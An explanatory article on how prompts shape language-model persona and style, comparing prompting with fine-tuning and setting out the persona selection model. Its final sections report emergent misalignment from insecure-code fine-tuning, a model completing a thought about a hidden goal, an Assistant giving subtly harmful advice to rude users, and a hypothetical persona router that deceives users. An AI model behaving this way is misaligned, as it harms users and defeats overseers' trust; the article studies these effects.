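# How prompts shape the persona and style of language models, and why the effect is hard to interpret

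## What does it mean to say that a prompt gives a model a persona?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts its reply, including the earlier turns of a conversation. The prompt determines the topic of the reply and much of its manner and apparent character. The same model can write like a tax lawyer after one prompt and like a bored teenager after another, and express opinions that fit the character, often when nobody has asked for the character or the opinions. Researchers call this giving the model a persona. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gave the claim its usual form when it tested a long prompt as an easy way to make a model behave well.

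### From text prediction to the chat assistant

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes how probable each possible next token is. The software picks one, appends it and repeats. In pre-training, developers run the model on an enormous collection of books, web pages, code and conversations, and improve its predictions by adjusting its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its calculations. A model that has had only pre-training is called a base model, and it continues whatever document it is given. Whether it answers a question depends on whether the document looks like one in which questions get answered.

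The persona a base model seems to have depends heavily on the document it is continuing. In an invented example, someone ends three texts with the question "Why didn't my bread rise?" and has a base model continue each one. The first text is a forum thread in which two posters have been insulting each other's sourdough, and a likely next post is "Because you cooked the yeast, genius. Try reading the recipe." The second is a page from a food chemistry textbook, with the question as a heading, and the continuation is more likely to be something like "Yeast cells die above roughly 60 °C, so overheated water is a common cause of failure." The third is a polite exchange between a customer and a flour company's help desk, and the model is likely to produce something like "I'm sorry to hear that! Could you tell me how warm the water was?" None of the texts contains an instruction, and the suspected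 cause is the same each time, but a reader would guess that the three replies had different authors.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, trace this to the training task: to predict how a forum discussion continues, a model has to simulate the people in it, including their goals and writing styles. Researchers who want simulated users can exploit this. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), one of the prompts for a base model is a Reddit thread with no instructions. It gives the thread's title and each post under its author's name, and ends with the name of the user who is to speak next.

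Most people only use language models that have been through post-training, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, adjusting its weights so that the assistant's replies are helpful and accurate. The character giving those replies is a chat model's default persona. Marks and colleagues call this character the Assistant and distinguish it from the model that generates its lines.

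A chat model still works by continuing text. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, software turns the messages of a chat into a single sequence of tokens, with markers for who is speaking, and the model continues that sequence. If the programmer leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Chats usually have a third role, "system", besides the user and the assistant. It holds the system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation, usually from the developer, and sets the model's role and manner. A chat model therefore has a persona, the Assistant, before anyone writes a prompt for it. A prompted persona, which comes from the prompt alone, has to displace or modify the Assistant.

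### Changing the prompt and changing the weights

Developers can also change a model's manner by fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and the new weights apply in every later conversation. A prompt changes the activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a text, but not the weights, so a new conversation without the prompt starts from the old behaviour. A change in behaviour produced this way is called in-context learning. An in-context example is a sample question and answer, or a whole sample conversation, placed in the prompt for the model to follow.

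Prompting a model with a text has a different effect from fine-tuning it on the same text. Askell and colleagues explain the difference in terms of P(X), the probability the model gives to a text X. Fine-tuning on a text C shifts P(X) towards texts like C. Prompting with C leaves P(X) unchanged and uses P(X|C), the probability of X given that C has just occurred. Their example is the list of numbers from 1 to 63. With the list in the prompt, a model gives 64 a very high probability of coming next. After fine-tuning on the list, the model does not predict 64 straight away, but it picks up the counting pattern once a sequence is under way. Similarly, a model prompted with a polite conversation continues that conversation, whereas a model fine-tuned on it becomes more likely to produce polite conversations in general.

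### Style and persona

In the bread example, both the style and the persona changed, but one can change without the other. Style is the manner of a text, including its tone, length, vocabulary and format. A persona is the character the model speaks as, with its traits, beliefs and values. Hugging Face's guide has an example in which mostly the style changes. A system prompt tells a chatbot to talk like a pirate, and a user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The reply is full of "matey" and "me hearties", but it gives the same answer an ordinary assistant would, which is none. By contrast, an editor could remove the insult and the sarcasm from the forum reply about the yeast, and the writer might still assume that the person asking is a fool.

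The literature is less precise than these definitions. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers often use "persona" but leave its meaning vague. It defines a persona as the set of hidden characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents. These include style, but only values must stay constant, so someone who writes formally at work and casually with friends can still have a single persona. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) also notes that the term has no precise definition. Its working definition is a disposition to behave in a certain way that a written description and a scoring guide can identify. It studies evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous personas. The first two concern a speaker's aims, while the paper describes impoliteness as a stylistic violation.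 The meaning of a reported shift in persona therefore depends on what the researchers scored, because a test of tone cannot show that any values changed.

### Instruction, example and incidental cue

A prompt can set style and persona in three ways. The most obvious is an instruction that begins "You are..." and names a role or trait. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, recommends setting a role in the system prompt and notes that a single sentence makes a difference. Such instructions depend on post-training, because base models have not been trained to follow system prompts. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore recast their instructions for base models as descriptions. They wrote about a man named Alex who intends to cause harm, then presented a situation in which Alex finds his neighbour's wallet.

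In-context examples set a persona by showing it, without having to name its traits. Anthropic's guide says examples are among the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure, but that they should vary enough that the model does not pick up unintended patterns. The model can also use features that the writer of the examples never thought about, such as every sample answer being two sentences long or agreeing with the user.

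Real prompts mix the methods, which makes it hard to attribute an effect to any one of them. People usually cite the 2021 prompt for the power of its fourteen sample conversations, but it opens with a paragraph describing an AI that tries to be helpful, polite, honest and "humble-but-knowledgeable". The text is public on a GitHub page by jareddk, *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*. Because the prompt includes both the description and the conversations, its effect can't be credited to the conversations alone.

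Incidental cues hint at who is writing without describing a character or showing one. They include format, spelling, tone, genre and the site the text seems to come from, and they count as incidental even when an experimenter adds them deliberately. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) tested a very small cue, a web address. Short texts were sampled from base models with and without en.wikipedia.org in front, then scored by an automatic toxicity classifier. The address lowered toxicity even in an ordinary base model, and lowered it more in one that had seen web addresses during training. Addresses invented to suit particular tests, such as that of a fictitious quiz site, barely changed the ordinary model's average accuracy, which went from 55.7 to 55.8 per cent.

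The style of a conversation is also a cue. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) compared lines written by sixteen models with the original lines in film scripts, radio interviews and everyday conversations. The models wrote one speaker's part from the sixth turn on. In 62.5 per cent of the comparisons, they matched the length of the preceding turn significantly more closely than the human speaker had, and in 79.2 per cent they reused more of its words. Base models generally did this more than post-trained ones, as one would expect of programs that continue documents. In the real chat logs studied in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026), users and models also drift towards each other's way of writing, and the models move further. Anthropic's guide makes use of this tendency, suggesting that developers who want fewer bullet points and headings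 in the output try removing them from the prompt.

Most of that concerns style, but *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) examined stated preferences. Five chat models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose between pairs of countries on questions such as which has better "vibes" or is more democratic. The question either stood alone or came up while the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. No prompt assigned the model a persona. When the researchers compared these settings two at a time for each model and question, the choices differed significantly in 37 per cent of comparisons. Changing the setting had a far larger effect than paraphrasing the question. All five models leaned more towards countries of the Global South in the video script than they did on average, and more towards the Global North when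 the question stood alone.

This is the closest real case to the bread example. However, the framing included an instruction to carry out a task, so it falls between an instruction and a cue. A model that writes a blogger's script may also be choosing what a blogger would say, which changes the character in the text but doesn't necessarily change anything more lasting.

### The observation of 2021 and its difficulty

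Askell and colleagues observe that, with the right prompt, a model adopts the "style and persona implicit in the prompt" and mostly keeps to them in what it writes afterward. They add that prompting can make use of small amounts of very good data and has the advantage that people can easily interpret the prompt.

"Implicit" covers the examples and incidental cues as well as the instructions, so the claim is broader than saying that models do as they are told. "Mostly" allows for lapses but doesn't specify how many or how soon. The remark about data reflects the fact that a few people can write a handful of excellent conversations in far less time than it takes to assemble a training set. Anyone can also read a prompt, dispute a sentence in it and delete that sentence, whereas fine-tuning leaves its result in the weights, where nobody can simply read it.

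The researchers offered prompting as a useful baseline and did not expect it to produce fully aligned behaviour, by which they meant behaviour that is helpful, honest and harmless. They worried that a prompt might only get a model to imitate some blend of its training data. Such a model could seem honest while being inaccurate about its own abilities, for instance by implying that it can book a flight. They also doubted that prompt design would carry over easily to models trained by other methods, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs.

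The 2021 claim about interpretation is right if interpreting a prompt means understanding what it says. But it can also mean knowing what the model will do after receiving the prompt, which is what a developer or safety inspector wants, and a readable prompt does not guarantee that. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) varied the politeness of questions that had a single correct answer and found that tone affected accuracy differently from model to model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst with a neutral tone, while the smaller Flash Lite did best with polite and other moderate tones. Anyone can recognize a polite prompt, but finding out whether politeness will help requires testing the particular model.

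Sometimes even a careful reader can't see what in a prompt changes a model's answer. Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, placed an irrelevant short story in plain English before a moral question. When they reworded the story's sentences, still in plain English and without changing their meaning, the model's usual answer went from no to yes.

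## Why can a few good examples in a prompt do so much?

The evidence for the 2021 claim came from a single prompt. Two of the researchers wrote it ad hoc, before the team had built any tests, and did not try to optimise it. It contains fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words, in which an AI assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. Askell and colleagues tested seven base models, ranging from 13 million to 52 billion weights, with and without the prompt. Those models are weak by 2026 standards, so the numbers are out of date. But because they were base models, any assistant-like behaviour had to come from the prompt.

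### The 2021 experiment

The main test consisted of about 200 comparisons that the researchers wrote, roughly fifty each on helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other matters. Each comparison paired a request with a better and a worse response, and the model passed if the better one scored higher. The score for a response *a* to a request *q* was log [P(*a*|*q*) / P(*a*)], which measures how much more probable the request makes the response. Raw probability would put long responses at a disadvantage, because every extra word makes a text less probable.

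The prompt raised accuracy on these comparisons and made it rise faster with model size. Scores on the harm comparisons went up even though none of the fourteen conversations in the prompt shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request, resisting manipulation or objecting to bad behaviour. The models also often avoided harmful behaviour in free conversation. Askell and colleagues regard this as a form of generalisation. They were not surprised that it was stronger in larger models, which are better at picking up the framing a prompt implies.

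The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in the test. They did not try to separate good behaviour from ability, so larger models scored somewhat better even without the prompt. The models did best on honesty, which the researchers found ironic because the same models made things up in conversation. It is evidently easier for a model to pick the more honest of two ready-made answers than to write an honest one.

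A second test measured toxic language. Each model continued 1,000 text openings, half of them toxic, and an automatic classifier scored the results. Without the prompt, toxicity rose with model size. The prompt reduced toxicity, and for the toxic openings the reduction was greater in larger models.

The comparison wasn't quite fair, though. The bare models continued the opening directly, but for the prompted models, the researchers wrapped it in a dialogue in which the user asks for a non-toxic completion and the assistant promises a harmless one. That request, rather than the fourteen conversations, may explain part of the drop. The score was also easy to change by accident. When the prompted models were allowed to continue past the assistant's reply, they also wrote the user's next line, typically some form of thanks, and these pleasant lines lowered the toxicity score more than the prompt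 did.

Developers worry that making a model better behaved will make it less capable, a loss called an alignment tax. The researchers tested the prompt on two sets of Python programming problems, using versions of the models with extra training on code. The smaller models did worse with the prompt, and the researchers presume that it confused them. The 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models did better with it. The text added around each problem may again have helped, because the assistant's reply opened with an assurance that it had tested the function and knew it to be correct. Like a Wikipedia address, that line is itself a cue, and it could make good code a more likely continuation.

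A single example conversation may be enough to produce most of the effect of a prompt containing fourteen. Paid workers chatted with pairs of models and picked the more helpful and honest reply, about 6,000 times in all. Against the full prompt, a prompt with just one conversation won 44 per cent of comparisons on the 13-billion-parameter model and 47 per cent on the 52-billion-parameter model, where 50 per cent would be a draw. But the workers may have missed some of the benefit of the other thirteen conversations. They also had trouble telling the two largest models apart, preferring the bigger one only 55 per cent of the time. The researchers did not believe that the two models were equally capable, and attributed the result to the workers' limited training and their incentive to finish quickly.

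### Continuing a list and learning it

Good results from fine-tuning often take hundreds or thousands of examples, so it needs explaining that a handful can be enough in a prompt. The explanation that Askell and colleagues give is that a prompt uses P(X|C) while fine-tuning shifts P(X). Putting numbers on their counting example shows why this favours the prompt. With C as the list 1, 2, …, 63, the definition of conditional probability gives

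P(64 | C) = P(1, 2, …, 63, 64) / P(1, 2, …, 63).

Both numbers on the right are tiny, because very few documents open by counting to 63. Suppose, as a made-up example, that one document in a million does, and that 98% of those go on to 64. Then P(C) is 0.000001 and P(64|C) is 0.98. The model's prediction after a prompt depends on the ratio of the two numbers, so it doesn't matter how rare the list was in the training data. The model only needs to have learned what usually follows such a list.

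Fine-tuning on C instead adjusts the weights on each pass so that the document "1, 2, …, 63" becomes more probable. This makes 1 a likelier first token, 2 a likelier token after 1, and so on. It doesn't make 64 a likely first token, since 64 is not in the list, and the models never learned to start with it, however confident they became at counting. The researchers plotted the models' errors beside Laplace's rule that if the sun has risen *n* times in a row, the chance that it fails to rise tomorrow is about 1/*n*. By that rule, the chance of a break after a count reaches 63 is about 1.6 per cent.

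The fourteen conversations replace the list, and the user's question begins the fifteenth. Fine-tuning on so little text is also risky in practice, because enough training to make a difference may cause the model to memorise the examples and lose some of its other abilities.

Askell and colleagues tried this too, and concluded that prompting can be better than fine-tuning when the dataset is very small. But their fine-tuned model improved when they added two conversations to its prompt. As the counting example would suggest, the model had already learned the pattern but did better once a sequence was under way.

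Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, offer a more general account. They value a set of examples by the number of bits it saves a model in predicting new data, and they prove that the average saving has three parts:

saving = information stored about the new data + prior repair − decoding loss.

The information term covers what the examples reveal about the particular question. Prior repair corrects the model's general expectations about what outputs look like, and even examples unrelated to the question can do this. Decoding loss is how far the model's prediction falls short of the best one it could have made from what it has stored. The equation holds whether the examples are in the prompt or in the weights.

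Prior repair explains the puzzling finding that sample answers help a model even when they are randomly assigned. The samples still convey the format, the range of possible answers and the subject area. A single sample conversation could help a base model in the same way, by showing that a question gets one useful reply before the next turn begins. That would explain why the other thirteen conversations added so little in 2021. This is only a guess, because Chlon and Huang's only comparison of prompting with fine-tuning on language used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and they did not study personas.

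Their equation also implies that if all the examples fit in the prompt, fine-tuning on them can't give the model any more information about the question. Fine-tuning can do better than prompting only by making better use of the same information.

According to the 2021 paper, one advantage of prompting is that it can exploit small amounts of very good data. Chlon and Huang illustrate why the quality matters, though their example comes from computer vision. A network that reconstructs three-dimensional shapes from scattered points needed 4.99 bits per location to encode one detail of a chair. A single patch of points that showed the detail cut this to 0.05 bits. Eight patches that missed it raised this to 9.06 bits, so more context made the predictions worse.

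### Nine examples against nine thousand

Several groups looked for the smallest amount of data that would turn a base model into an assistant. Zhou, Liu and colleagues, in *LIMA* (2023), fine-tuned a large base model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples and got a capable chat model. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), used a prompt with as few as three fixed examples, without changing the weights.

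Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, gave a base model, the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, an average of nine sample questions and answers before each request. GPT-4 then compared the replies with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The base model won 11.4 per cent of the comparisons without examples and 78.4 per cent with them. Guanaco, a model of the same size fine-tuned on about 9,000 examples, won 76.9 per cent. Meta's chat version of Llama 2, which Han estimates was trained on three million pieces of data, won 84.1 per cent.

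Comparing the nine examples in the prompt with Guanaco's nine thousand overstates what the prompt achieved. Guanaco was built on the previous generation of Llama. More importantly, the nine examples changed with every request. A search program picked the most relevant ones from a pool of 9,716, so Han also needed a large dataset, even if the model saw only a little of it at a time. Examples picked at random from the pool still produced about three quarters of the improvement, with a win rate of 62.9 per cent. Any decent examples of an assistant's responses seem to help a base model a great deal, and relevant ones help it further.

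Han also argues that using so few examples makes a model's behaviour easier to understand, but one of his tests supports this only in part. When asked for a brutal insult with swearing, the prompted model sometimes declined politely and sometimes complied. In the top five examples that the search program had found, the assistant refused in two and replied normally in three, and Han conjectures that this mixture caused the inconsistency. The conjecture is plausible, and nobody could have made it by inspecting the weights of a fine-tuned model. But Han made it after seeing the model's replies, and reading the five examples beforehand would not have told him whether the model would refuse on the next run.

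### The same examples in the prompt and in the weights

Many early comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning changed several things at once, often testing a large prompted model against a small fine-tuned one, as Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues pointed out in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023). When the researchers used the same models and number of examples for both methods, fine-tuned models could also do well on unfamiliar kinds of test data, which many people had considered a strength of prompting.

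The balance depends on how many examples there are. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 23 reasoning tasks with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2. The study compared putting the examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on them, and doing both. Doing both meant training the model on prompts that contained examples, then including examples again when the model was in use. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

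| Model size | Examples | Prompt only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 30 | 37.2 | 27.3 | 55.3 |
| 2 billion | about 150 | 37.6 | 50.7 | 67.5 |
| 9 billion | 30 | 57.1 | 52.8 | 68.7 |
| 9 billion | about 150 | 56.6 | 69.7 | 78.7 |
| 27 billion | 30 | 64.6 | 62.6 | 72.3 |
| 27 billion | about 150 | 64.2 | 72.6 | 81.8 |

With 30 examples, prompting does better than fine-tuning at every model size, but with 150 it does worse. Prompting gains little from the extra examples, while fine-tuning keeps improving. The number of examples fine-tuning needs to overtake prompting isn't fixed, however. When Bornschein and colleagues switched to LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, the 9-billion-parameter model reached 59.1 per cent with 30 examples and did better than prompting.

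It also matters whether the model can already do the task. In one test the model had to label each digit in a string of twenty ones and zeros as "Even" or "Odd", according to a running count. With 300 examples in its prompt, the largest Gemma model got barely 2 per cent of the strings right. Fine-tuning on about 100 examples raised that to 100 per cent, and the combined method needed only about 30. But when the task was translating Kurdish and Bemba into English, fine-tuning gave slightly worse results than prompting. Bornschein and colleagues suspect that the models were using a skill from pre-training, and that a few hundred extra examples could only weaken it.

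This partly explains why the 2021 prompt succeeded. Pre-training data is full of polite people answering questions in help forums, interviews and customer service, so a model has already learned how such people write. The fourteen conversations only had to show that this style was called for, which takes far fewer examples than teaching a new skill.

The choice of model also makes a large difference. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught artificial languages to eighteen open base models of up to 13 billion weights. Each language was a set of grammatical rules for arranging symbols, so it could not have been in any model's training data. The prompts contained only sample strings, because models might respond differently to instructions. The researchers tested whether each model gave a higher probability to a correct new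 string than to one with a single error. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

After fine-tuning on several hundred strings, all the models scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the model families ranged from 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral down to 0.59 for Llama 3. Newer and larger models weren't reliably better, since the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 did better than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Prompting results also changed when the researchers kept the grammar but replaced the symbols, and were worst with symbols the models had rarely seen in pre-training.

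Ghosh and colleagues also tested the models on related languages with some of the rules changed. Fine-tuning lost its advantage there and did about as well as examples in the prompt. Both methods managed only the language closest to the one in the examples.

In a different test of generalisation, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash did better when facts were in its prompt than when it had trained on them. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave the model made-up facts such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and checked whether it could infer the reverse, that glon are less dangerous than femp.

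The gap between training and prompting was widest with descriptions of fictional celebrities. A model trained on sentences that gave the name first scored close to zero when it had to pick the right name for a description, because it always chose names that had appeared as answers during training. With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model got nearly everything right. Prompting also did better on syllogisms, though it hardly helped with categories that had only one fact in the data.

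The studies by Ghosh and by Lampinen don't really contradict each other. A changed grammar contains rules that the examples never showed, whereas a model can work out the reversed facts logically from the originals. Neither study is directly about personas, but Lampinen's result makes the harm scores of 2021 less mysterious, because a model can apparently do more with the examples in its prompt than repeat them. Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model. They also found that fine-tuning did as well as prompting, and often better, after they had a model work out the implications of the facts from a prompt and added those to the training data.

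### Imitating a style

All those tests have right answers. Tone of voice is closer to the subject of the 2021 claim, and recent evidence on tone suggests that training works better than prompting. In *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, Marquardt and Brule (2025) wanted models to answer questions in a relaxed, spoken manner suitable for a voice assistant. They counted an answer as conversational if it scored at least 60 on the Flesch reading-ease scale, a standard measure of readability.

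With a system prompt that requested this manner and included the target score, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini succeeded in 29.4 per cent of its answers and GPT-4.1 mini in 45.6 per cent. After fine-tuning on 100 sample answers, both succeeded in about 90 per cent. Using 9,000 samples raised this to close to 98 per cent, so most of the improvement came from the first 100.

The study is weaker evidence against prompting than it appears. The system prompt contained only instructions, while the fine-tuned models were trained on examples, so the study compares instructions with examples. Marquardt and Brule also selected the training answers by their reading-ease score, the same measure they used in the test. A short, choppy answer can score well on that measure without sounding like speech.

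Success with 100 samples depended on the training settings. Across eighteen combinations of settings for a small Llama model, results ranged from 23.2 to 95.1 per cent, with only three above 90. Restack, which sponsored the research, sells software for deploying custom models.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) prompted GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to write passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of fifty well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Each prompt contained twenty excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and an outline of what should happen in the passage. Writers from leading American creative writing programmes worked from the same material. Other writers from these programmes and a panel of general readers then compared the human and machine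 passages without knowing which was which.

The expert readers strongly preferred the human passages. Their odds of choosing the machine's passage were about one sixth of their odds of choosing the human one for likeness to the author, and about one eighth for quality. General readers had no clear preference on likeness but preferred the machine's passages on quality.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of thirty living authors. After this, the experts also favoured the machine's text, with an estimated 74 per cent probability of choosing it for likeness and 58 per cent for quality. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analyses the same kind of contest. Experts chose the human text in 82.7 per cent of cases against prompted models, but chose the machine's in 62 per cent after fine-tuning.

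Prompting used twenty excerpts, while fine-tuning used whole collections of novels. Fine-tuning helped no more for authors with large bodies of work than for those with small ones, which suggests that the quantity of data wasn't decisive. But even the smallest collection was far larger than twenty excerpts, and the study didn't test fine-tuning on just those twenty, so we don't know whether a much smaller training set would have been enough.

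The text itself offers a better clue to the difference. An automatic detector identified 97 per cent of the prompted passages as machine-written, but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. The prompted passages contained more clichés and similar habits of AI prose, and the experts rated them lower for it. The twenty excerpts evidently showed the models what to imitate without removing the voice they already had.

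The base models of 2021 had no default voice. They had learned many styles in pre-training, and a prompt only had to bring out one of them. The models in both of these style studies had already been through post-training, so a prompt also had to move them away from the Assistant persona. This may be the main reason a few examples seemed so much more powerful in 2021 than in 2025, but no one has tested it by giving the same prompts to base and post-trained versions of one model.

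### What each method costs

Writing a few examples takes a developer little effort, but the model has to process them again for each conversation, and they take up room. The 2021 prompt left only about 1,500 of the models' 8,192 tokens for the conversation. Askell and colleagues introduced context distillation partly to get that space back. It trains a model to behave as though the prompt were still there. Many later models accept far longer texts, but long prompts still make replies slower and more expensive.

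In the study of literary style, prompting cost about $3 in fees for 100,000 words. Fine-tuning cost between $25 and $276 for the same amount of text, depending on the author, with a median of $81. Nearly all of that was for the initial training. Marquardt and Brule trained their small Llama model on a single graphics processor.

Training also requires finding settings that suit the data. Bornschein and colleagues found that using the same training settings for all tasks, instead of choosing them for each task, reduced the 9-billion-parameter model's score with 150 examples from 69.7 to 60.2 per cent. The same change reduced the combined method's score by only one point.

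Prompts are easier to change than fine-tuned weights. Han notes that a company can load one model on all its servers and use prompts to give each customer a different character, whereas with fine-tuning it may end up with a separate set of weights for each customer.

The prompt is the sensible place to begin for a developer who has a few dozen good examples or fewer and wants a style that pre-training data covers well. Fine-tuning is worthwhile when there are a hundred examples or more, when the task is new to the model, when the model's default voice keeps showing through, or when traffic is heavy enough that a long prompt costs more than fine-tuning. The two also work together. With thirty examples, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had both training and examples in its prompt got 68.7 per cent of its answers right, while a model three times its size with only the prompt got 64.6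 per cent.

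## How does a model get from a few examples to a character?

The 2021 prompt made models better at avoiding harm even though none of its conversations includes a refusal, so the models must have done more than copy them. The usual explanation is that the model infers what sort of person would have written the text so far and continues as that person would. Someone who has answered fourteen questions politely and carefully is unlikely to explain how to poison a neighbour's dog, so a refusal becomes a likely continuation.

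Jacob Andreas argued for a version of this in 2022, proposing that a model trained on the writing of many people comes to represent the state of mind of whoever is writing. The same year, the pseudonymous author janus distinguished the model from the characters it simulates in the essay "Simulators". In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues described the behaviour of chatbots as role play. Marks and colleagues credit all three and don't claim the idea is original. They wanted to name it, collect the evidence and work out what it implies for AI development.

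### A mixture of possible authors

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* puts the idea into a formula. Let x be a conversation so far, y the next thing someone says, and c the speaker, including personality, mood, beliefs and goals. In slightly simplified notation,

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x, c) p(c|x), summed over all possible speakers c.

The formula averages what each possible speaker would say next, weighted by how probable that speaker is given the conversation. It describes human conversation, and a base model that has learned to predict enough human conversation should come close to the same probabilities. To reply, the model in effect picks a plausible speaker and writes that speaker's next line. The training data doesn't label the speakers, so the model has to learn about them from the text alone.

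A short prompt can describe many different speakers. "A retired nurse from Leeds" fits thousands of people, and a base model might produce one who misses her job in one run and one who hated it in the next. The paper doesn't count this as an error, because a few traits never specify an individual. To keep the second nurse, an experimenter has to add her new traits to the prompt before asking anything else.

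The same paper argues that post-training largely removes this flexibility because developers want one consistent voice, so the personality part of c becomes nearly independent of the conversation. In seven pairs of models, the post-trained versions predicted their own sentences much better than human ones, while the base versions predicted both about equally well. This shows that post-training narrows the range of what a model writes, but not that a prompt can no longer change the character. Marks and colleagues think it still can.

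### The persona selection model

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues covers post-training as well as prompts. Pre-training teaches a model a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about the Assistant, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training supplies evidence about these hypotheses. When developers train the model to give reply y to request x, hypotheses that predicted y gain weight and those that predicted something else lose it. Marks and colleagues stress that the result is still a distribution, so chance and the contents of the prompt still affect which version of the Assistant appears in a given conversation. To predict what an AI system will do, they recommend asking what the Assistant, as the model represents it, would do.

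For any piece of training data, they ask what sort of character would say y in response to x. Training on the pair should make the Assistant more like that character. The same question applies to prompts, because the examples in a prompt are also evidence about the Assistant's character. This account explains why a long enough run of examples can weaken trained behaviour. If the assistant in the prompt has complied with every harmful request so far, the evidence that it complies with everything becomes overwhelming.

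The best-known case comes from fine-tuning. Models trained to write code with security holes that nobody asked for have expressed a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. This is an example of emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues reason that a person who slips vulnerabilities into someone else's program is more likely than most to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic, so the training makes the model more likely to take on such a character. Similarly, a model trained to use archaic names for birds has claimed that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might.

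These explanations came after the results, so they are less convincing than predictions would have been. Careless programmers write plenty of insecure code without meaning any harm, so if the fine-tuned models had only become sloppy, the guiding question could have explained that just as easily. One reply is that the training only has to make malicious characters more probable than before, and that even the misaligned models behave maliciously only some of the time. The bird names are harder to dismiss, because hardly anyone alive uses them.

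Other evidence comes from behaviour that post-training had no obvious reason to produce. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the opening of a private thought about not revealing its secret goal, the model completed it by saying the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. The models seem to have picked up these behaviours from the people and machines in their training data.

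Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the Assistant may not be one coherent persona across all contexts, that models don't always stay in character, and that post-training can teach new skills. For instance, no persona in the pre-training data knows the syntax Claude uses to call software tools. On their account, the model learns that the Assistant is someone who knows it.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested which characters a model draws on. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving and receiving advice. In 100 of the stories, a helpful adviser is insulted and from then on gives subtly harmful advice. In ordinary chats afterwards, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. Without those 100 stories, the rate with rude users was 0.9 per cent.

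In other experiments, helpful characters in the stories had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another. The Assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit more often, but when a system prompt made the persona unhelpful, it picked up the dismissive characters' habit more often. Base models given a persona through examples in the prompt behaved similarly. The Assistant also picked up more from characters attached to universities such as Yale and Cambridge than from otherwise identical characters at less prestigious ones. Presumably nobody designed the Assistant to resemble a graduate of an elite university.

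These results support the idea that models place characters by similarity. But *Story Imprinting* notes a possible conflict with the persona selection model, because the stories contain humans but no AI. The guiding question also raises a problem here. In training, the Assistant wrote a story, and the sort of character who writes a story about a treacherous adviser is an author. Most such authors would not sabotage a stranger's wiring after an insult, so the account must also explain why the adviser's habits pass to the narrator.

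### What lies behind the character

Marks and colleagues leave open how complete their account is. They ask whether someone who knew everything about the Assistant's traits, beliefs and goals could still be surprised by the system's behaviour, and describe two opposing views. In one, the model is a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction that wears the Assistant as a mask. It has its own, possibly alien, aims and might drop the mask in an unusual situation. In the other, the model is like an operating system or a simulation engine. It has no aims, and computes what the Assistant would do much as the laws of physics determine what people do.

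In one intermediate view, a model might have a simple mechanism for choosing which persona speaks, and this "router" could serve a goal that no persona has. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to answer well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Switching would deceive the user even though neither character lies. In other intermediate views, a model might play a character who in turn plays the Assistant, or follow the plot of a story in which a helpful assistant slowly goes bad.

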